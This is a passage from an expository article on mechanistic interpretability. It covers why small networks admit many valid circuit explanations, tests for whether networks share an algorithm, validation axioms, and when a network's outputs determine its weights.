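Many of the 24 interpretations also differ only in what a gate would do if "neither" were true and "not both" false, or in some similar case that no input produces. If we count interpretations as the same when they give every neuron the same values on all four inputs, only six remain. Patching could distinguish some of the interpretations grouped together this way, because copying one neuron's activation from the run on 11 and the other's from the run on 00 creates the missing combination.

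The formula-first search on this network has a similar problem. It tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four matched. Two of them, "not both, and A or B" and "not (both or neither)", are the same formula with 0 and 1 swapped at the intermediate steps. The other two are related in the same way, so there are two different formulas. One combines "not both" with "A or B", and the other does the same and then checks the result against "A or B" again. The published counts therefore overstate the number of different explanations, but even a strict count leaves more than one.

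### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for formulas rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. The researchers skipped the densest circuits to save time, so a full search would have found more.

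Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. The effect levelled off after four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs nearly halved the average number of circuits, from 52 to 29, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,270 to 16,400. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations, so training alone can't be the cause.

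The researchers could not list every explanation for a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. But in its last few layers alone, they found 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' part of the computation.

### Six ways to recognise a permutation

Even if a network has many valid explanations, we might still be able to tell whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a test for this that doesn't require an explanation of either network. They tried it on a task with known algorithms, which is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it:

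| Algorithm | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sort the list and check that all differences between neighbours are equal |
| 2 | Sort in descending order, add each number's position to it, and check that all the sums are equal |
| 3 | Sort, interleave the list with its reverse, add neighbours, and check that all the sums are equal |
| 4 | Sort and check that odd and even numbers alternate |
| 5 | Look for two equal numbers, add neighbours in the result, and check that all the sums are equal |
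| 6 | Replace each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, and look for two equal counts |

Sun and Toneva describe the first four as based on sorting and the last two as based on counting. They turned each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers and a wide range of widths. The training kept each variant's internal states in line with the original algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

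The test, called Congruity, compares activations. To compare networks X and Y, it takes a third network, X′, that is known to use the same algorithm as X. It then checks whether X's activations are more similar to those of X′ or of Y, where similarity means how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other. If X and Y use the same algorithm, X′ should be the more similar one only about half of the time. The test repeats this with the roles of X and Y reversed. If the network known to share the algorithm is more similar in a fraction f of all comparisons, the score is

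1 − |2f − 1|,

which is 1 when f is one half and 0 when f is 1.

Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 (an f of about 79%) between different sorting algorithms, of which there were four, and 0.01 (an f of 99.5%) between sorting and counting algorithms. The test therefore separated the individual algorithms and showed which were related.

Queries might also separate some of these networks, because networks with 96% accuracy can make different mistakes. Algorithm 1, as Sun and Toneva summarise it, would accept ten copies of the number 3, since the differences are all 0. Congruity doesn't depend on finding such an input.

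Sun and Toneva also applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found different circuits for this task in the two families. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. These scores fit the earlier findings but are weaker evidence than the permutation experiment, because differences in the families' training data or design could also make their activations less similar.

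### Why the level of description matters

Suppose one network computes parity by updating a running bit and another does it by counting the 1s. Whether they use the same algorithm depends on how much detail we include in the description. "Reads a string and outputs its parity" correctly describes both.

Sun and Toneva prove a general version of this. If two networks count as equivalent whenever their computations match at some level of description, then any two networks with the same outputs are equivalent, because they match at the level that has only an input and an output. Requiring the description to include some internal steps doesn't help much. In one part of the proof, they construct a third network that runs both computations side by side and averages their outputs, so each computation is a valid description of that third network. In another part, they show that a lossless translation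 between the two computations exists if each has at least one unused variable, because a single real number can encode any quantity of other numbers.

To compare algorithms, we must therefore first decide which intermediate quantities a description has to include. For parity, we could require the parity so far after each symbol. The running-bit network computes this, while a transformer that adds up all the 1s in one step does not.

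We also have to limit how activations translate into the quantities in the description. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, arbitrarily complicated translations can match any network to any algorithm, and the match will pass every patching test. On the sentence-completion task, even language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, gave a perfect match. The translation itself was performing the computation attributed to the network, as can happen with a flexible probe.

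Restricting the translation to linear maps removes this problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and some evidence suggests that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues also found that the longer they trained a model, the simpler the translation could be. The complexity of the translation may therefore also be evidence, although they know of no principled way to weigh it against accuracy.

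### Agreement at every step

An automaton extracted by L* only has to give the same answers as the network. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out what more a mechanistic description has to do. They divide both the network and the description into the same number of steps, and define one function that translates activations into the description's terms and another that translates back. They then propose four axioms:

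| Axiom | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | After the description has run from the input through any step, its state matches the one read from the network |
| Component equivalence | The same holds when a step starts from the state read from the network just before it |
| Prefix replaceability | The network gives the same answer if the description takes over all steps up to a given point |
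| Component replaceability | The network gives the same answer if the description takes over a single step |

Each axiom has to hold for all but a fraction ε of inputs, and researchers can estimate that fraction by sampling. The prefix axioms are there because small errors in single steps can add up.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves a logic puzzle called 2-SAT with 99.76% accuracy. The input is a list of ten clauses such as "x₀ or not x₂", with up to five true-or-false variables, and the network determines whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. The researchers concluded from its attention patterns and neurons that the first layer parses the text into clauses and the second tests the 32 possible assignments, using 34 neurons that become active for formulas with certain solutions. The network answers yes if any of these neurons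 is active.

They had two accounts of what makes a neuron active. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of assignments and becomes active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other is a decision tree for each neuron, in which a satisfying assignment can also make the neuron less active. The error rates below are upper 95% confidence limits:

| Account of the neurons | Wrong about which neurons are active | Wrong about the network's answer |
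|---|---|---|
| List of assignments | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The simpler account was better at predicting the network's answers and worse at predicting its internal state. Someone who compared only outputs would choose it, even though it is the less accurate description of how the network reaches those outputs. (The middle column counts a formula as an error if the account is wrong about any of the 34 neurons.)

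The replaceability tests also depend on how the researchers translate the description back into activations. When they substituted the description for the first two steps, they had to give active neurons an artificially high activation. Without this, the network's answer changed for about 25% of formulas with the decision trees and 13% with the lists.

A second case shows that whether an explanation passes can depend on how internal values are compared. Palumbo and colleagues tested an earlier explanation of a network that adds two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113. The explanation matched every test input when they treated internal values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. It failed on every input when they instead rounded the values of one step to one decimal place. The axioms can rank explanations and reject bad ones, but they don't guarantee that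 only one will pass, and Palumbo and colleagues don't claim that they are always sufficient.

### Competing circuits in language models

Researchers have found several circuits for the same behaviour in language models, though nobody can list every explanation of such a model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied questions that take two steps. For example, one question about *The Lion King* requires a model to work out that the main character is Simba before it can give the answer, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the main character often changed the answer to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. Across three small models, the full group changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

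The neurons' effects roughly added up, so any subset with a large enough total effect could change the answer. Separate subsets were more common when the model had only a weak preference for the original answer. These subsets are therefore not necessarily rival mechanisms, but the result does show that more than one set of neurons may be able to change the answer.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why the choice of intervention matters. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, but replacing their activations with ones recorded on questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The preference depended partly on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city.

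In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that different circuits can be samples of a single mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task of copying a sequence of tokens, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but the connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits accounted for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers they had trained to use two separate rules.

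Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method instead of the inputs, with less reassuring results. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on the sentence-completion task, using thousands of combinations of settings from published work. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The most common description located the behaviour in many components of the early layers, and the second most common in a few components of the late layers.

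Part of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were most involved. The random choice of prompts made almost no difference, which suggests the two studies are compatible. Repeated searches with one method may find interchangeable parts of the same mechanism, while different methods can find parts that do different things.

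A model can also have more than one mechanism for what we call a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found with one version of a task can work poorly on another. It proposes grouping examples by how the model processes them and finding a circuit for each group. In that case, several explanations can be correct, each for its own inputs.

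### Stricter tests or several explanations

One response is to make the tests stricter, for example by preferring the smallest circuit. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, this did not single out one explanation, and they see little reason to reject an entirely different account because it needs one more neuron. *Certified Circuits* (2026) focuses on stability, since small changes to the examples used to find a circuit can produce a very different one. A stable circuit is easier for other researchers to reproduce, but a method could return the same circuit every time even when several are valid.

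Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including why the parts it omits don't matter. This requirement would count against many of the 85 XOR circuits, because each omits parts of the network that could compute XOR without it. Méloux and colleagues also mention checking explanations against several different criteria, as neuroscientists do.

Their other suggestion is to accept several explanations and judge them by their use. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who wants to know which neurons to change to get a different answer may not mind that another set would also work, but someone who wants to remove a capability needs to know about the other set, because the network could still use it.

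Inspection can still rule out explanations that queries can't. All 56 formulas that Méloux and colleagues tried on their second network give the right answer for all four inputs, so no query could have ruled out any of them. Patching, which changes the network's activations, ruled out 52. The remaining four also predict how the network responds to these changes, which its ordinary answers do not reveal. If two explanations predict different responses to the same change, making that change will rule out at least one of them.

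## Networks whose answers determine their weights

For some kinds of network, the exact outputs on all possible inputs determine nearly every weight. Mathematicians call such a network identifiable, meaning that any network of the same type and size that computes the same function must have the same weights, apart from a few changes that never affect an output.

### Changes that no output reveals

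A network that multiplies its input by 2 in one layer and by 3 in the next computes 6x. A network with weights 1 and 6 also computes 6x, so no query can distinguish the two. Their intermediate values still differ. For an input of 5, the value between the layers is 10 in the first network and 5 in the second.

Every network with ReLU layers allows two kinds of change to its weights that leave its answers the same: reordering the units in a layer and rescaling a unit. A ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero, so doubling everything that goes into it doubles what comes out, and halving its output weight cancels the change. For example, 6·max(0, x + 2) and 3·max(0, 2x + 4) are equal for every x. The factor has to be positive, because max(0, −x) does not equal −max(0, x).

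Attention layers allow more changes to the weights that leave the function the same. An attention head uses a query matrix and a key matrix to decide how much attention to give each position, but only their product matters, so we can multiply one by any invertible matrix if we multiply the other by a matching inverse. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes the full set of such changes, which also includes reordering the heads and a similar paired change to two other matrices. Outside a negligible set of weights, two attention layers that compute the same function differ only by these changes. Rotary position encoding, which many recent language models use, allows far fewer of them because it inserts a rotation between the query and key matrices.

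These changes can mislead someone who does have the weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that rescaling a head's query and key weights can change how the heads rank by gradient size without changing any output. A researcher who uses this ranking to find important heads may pick different heads in an equivalent copy of the model.

### Where the function bends

The output of a ReLU network is made up of straight pieces, and the places where they meet correspond to individual units. Take a network with one input and two hidden units that computes

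f(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) − 3·max(0, x − 4).

| Range of x | Active units | Slope of f |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | 0 |
| 1 to 4 | First | 2 |
| Above 4 | Both | −1 |

The position of each bend gives the ratio of a unit's bias to its input weight. The change in slope, 2 at the first bend and −3 at the second, gives the unit's output weight multiplied by the size of its input weight. The flat stretch on the left shows that both units are inactive there. If we know that the network has two hidden units, these facts determine all its weights except for the units' order and scale.

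In a network with two inputs, x and y, the boundary where a first-layer unit switches on is a straight line, but a second-layer unit's boundary is usually bent. Suppose the first layer computes max(0, x) and max(0, y), and a second-layer unit becomes active when the first value plus twice the second exceeds 4. Where x and y are both positive, the boundary is the line x + 2y = 4. Where y is negative, the second value is zero, so the boundary is x = 4, and where x is negative, the boundary is y = 2. The boundary bends where a first-layer unit switches on or off, and the slope of the middle piece shows that the second weight is twice the first.

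Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that this works at any depth, again outside a negligible set of networks. Where two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the later layer. If neither bends, the two units are in the same layer. The bends can therefore reveal the number and width of the layers as well as the weights.

Their proof requires that the output bend whenever a unit switches on or off, and that the boundaries of any two connected units cross somewhere. The second condition fails, for instance, if a unit is active only when some unit in the previous layer is inactive. The weight between them then never affects the output, so no query can determine it.

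Rolnick and Körding tested a query method on small networks, including some trained to recognise handwritten digits. It recovered the first layer of networks with two to four hidden layers, and the second layer of those with two, although many researchers had assumed that the effects of different units were too entangled to separate. The errors were very small, but the method sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights. They note that adding noise to the outputs would make it fail.

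### How often the weights remain open

For networks with one hidden layer, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) cites a proof that reordering and rescaling units are the only changes to the weights that preserve the function, unless two units switch on along the same boundary. For deeper networks, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that if a network has at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer, some choices of its weights are identifiable, and so are all choices close enough to them. The "most" in the title refers to network sizes, so the result doesn't mean that most trained networks are identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar also found networks in which every unit is necessary but the function still doesn't determine the weights.

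Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, give a complete answer for networks with two hidden layers, the first of which is no wider than the input. Apart from a negligible set, such a network is identifiable unless the second hidden layer has one of these patterns of signs:

| Weights and biases in the second hidden layer | Why the function leaves something open |
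|---|---|
| A unit's incoming weights and bias are all negative | The unit is never active, so its output weights don't matter |
| A unit's incoming weights and bias are all positive | The unit is always active, so the output bias can offset a change in its bias |
| Every unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, while its other weights and its bias are negative | The point where that first-layer unit switches on leaves no bend in the output, so it can move |

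In the third pattern, an inactive outer unit hides the point where an inner unit switches on. For example, max(0, max(0, x) − 1) and max(0, max(0, x + 0.5) − 1.5) both equal max(0, x − 1). The inner unit switches on at x = 0 in the first and at x = −0.5 in the second, but the outer unit in both stays inactive until x exceeds 1.

We can work out how common these patterns are if every sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. With ten units in the first hidden layer, each second-layer unit has ten incoming weights and a bias. All 11 signs agree with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so among ten such units there is about a 1% chance that at least one has matching signs. The third pattern is much rarer. Narrow first layers have much higher rates:

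| Units in first hidden layer | Units in second hidden layer | Networks that are not identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 94% |
| 5 | 10 | 27% |
| 10 | 10 | 1% |
| 20 | 20 | 0.002% |

These rates are for random weights, and training may favour some patterns of signs over others.

A network's answers seem to determine less about its weights as layers are added. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) counted the independent ways small changes to the weights could alter a random network's function. With ten inputs and ten units per hidden layer, the count reached its maximum in 48% of networks with three hidden layers but only 3% of those with five. The true shares could be higher, because the researchers checked a finite sample of inputs and may have missed some effects.

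A deep network may not be identifiable even if each pair of neighbouring hidden layers is, as Gegenfurtner and colleagues showed by constructing an example. In their network, the first two layers produce only a limited range of values, and every unit in the third layer is active throughout that range.

### Linear networks and the shape of an elephant

A network with only linear layers computes a function with no bends, so its answers reveal much less about its weights. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses two-layer linear networks. We can multiply the first layer by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse without changing the output, just as 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 give the same product. In one example, a network had to link items to their positions in a hierarchy. The researchers chose weights that solved the task perfectly but arranged the items'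 hidden representations in the shape of an elephant.

This is a problem for a common way of comparing networks, which is to check whether the same inputs have similar hidden representations in each. Two linear networks can give the same outputs but have completely different patterns of similarity. Braun and colleagues show that networks with the same pattern can also give different outputs.

Other requirements can narrow the choice. If the sum of the squared weights must also be as small as possible, the hidden representations can only rotate or reflect, which leaves the similarities between inputs unchanged. Requiring the network to tolerate errors in its weights also restricts the representations. If both weights in the one-input example have small, independent random errors, the average squared error in their product is roughly proportional to the sum of their squares. That sum is 13 for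 2 and 3, 37 for 1 and 6, and 12 at best, when both weights equal √6. Braun and colleagues found that neither tolerating noisy inputs nor performing well on new data restricts the representations in this way. Their simulations of nonlinear networks gave similar results. Matching outputs alone are therefore weak evidence of similar representations, but they are better evidence if both networks also had to tolerate noisy weights.

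### The final layer of a language model

Language models contain nonlinear layers, but they usually end with a linear step that multiplies the final hidden vector by a matrix to get a score for every token. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two models give identical scores on every input, an invertible linear map converts one model's final hidden vectors into the other's. If the last step also adds biases, the map may include a constant shift, which makes it affine.

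The proof assumes that both final layers have the same number of dimensions, that the hidden vectors span all of them, and that the matrix has full rank, so different vectors give different scores. We can then calculate each model's hidden vector from its scores with a linear map. Since both models give the same scores, we can also convert one model's vectors into the other's with a linear map. A linear probe for the final layer of one model therefore has an exact counterpart for the other.

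A matrix can have full rank in this sense only if the network has at least as many scores as final hidden dimensions. Language models usually meet this condition because they have large vocabularies, but a network with 100 final hidden units and a single yes-or-no score does not. The result also doesn't extend to earlier layers, where two models could still use different algorithms.

Lee and Kondor show that if the scores are only approximately equal, the final layers still match approximately, although some matrices greatly magnify small differences. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models can have dissimilar representations even when their output probabilities are nearly the same, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is consistent with Lee and Kondor's result because the score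 of a very unlikely token can change a lot with almost no effect on the divergence.

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that the exact outputs of a single attention layer with one head determine the product of its query and key matrices, provided that the head contributes to the output. This product determines how much attention the head gives to each position. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) extends the result to layers with several heads. Heads with identical attention count as one, and they disappear if their contributions cancel. Neither result covers a transformer with many layers. Bhattamishra and colleagues report that other researchers have recovered limited information from a deployed language model, including its width and some of its weights.

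### Exact numbers and yes-or-no answers

The strongest of these results assume that we know the type of network, see its exact numerical outputs, and can compare them on every input. The query algorithms that extract automata usually get yes-or-no answers on finitely many strings, which is far less information.

If the network f(x) from earlier answers only yes or no, accepting x when f(x) is positive, it accepts every x between 1 and 10. A network that computes max(0, x − 1) − 3·max(0, x − 7) accepts the same range by the same rule, although its second unit switches on at 7 instead of 4. The yes-or-no answers can't distinguish the two networks because they don't show where the output bends.

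Finitely many yes-or-no answers can never determine the weights exactly. As long as none of the network's scores lies exactly on the threshold, we can change every weight slightly without changing any of the answers. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that, under some extra assumptions, yes-or-no answers can determine a single attention head approximately if the inputs can be any real vectors. One can then adjust an input gradually until the answer changes, which isn't possible when the inputs are strings of 0s and 1s.

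Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Finite Probes Suffice* that no finite set of inputs can distinguish all ReLU networks, even if we know the exact outputs. For example, the network max(0, x − 2.2) − 2·max(0, x − 2.5) + max(0, x − 2.8) outputs zero except when x is between 2.2 and 2.8, so testing it only on whole numbers would suggest that it always outputs zero.

The title of their paper refers to networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. If such a network has q weights and biases, its exact outputs on almost any 2q + 1 inputs determine the function it computes. A network with 100 inputs and three layers of 100 tanh units has 30,300 weights and biases, so the theorem requires outputs on 60,601 inputs. If we can also record the activations of every layer, 101 inputs are almost always enough to determine the weights themselves.

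Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres write in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) that recovering a network's weights guarantees that its internal features can be interpreted. That claim is too strong, since the small XOR network had 85 valid circuits even with its weights fully known. Someone who recovers a network's weights has the same weights as its developers, up to changes that don't affect its outputs, but still has to work out what the weights do.
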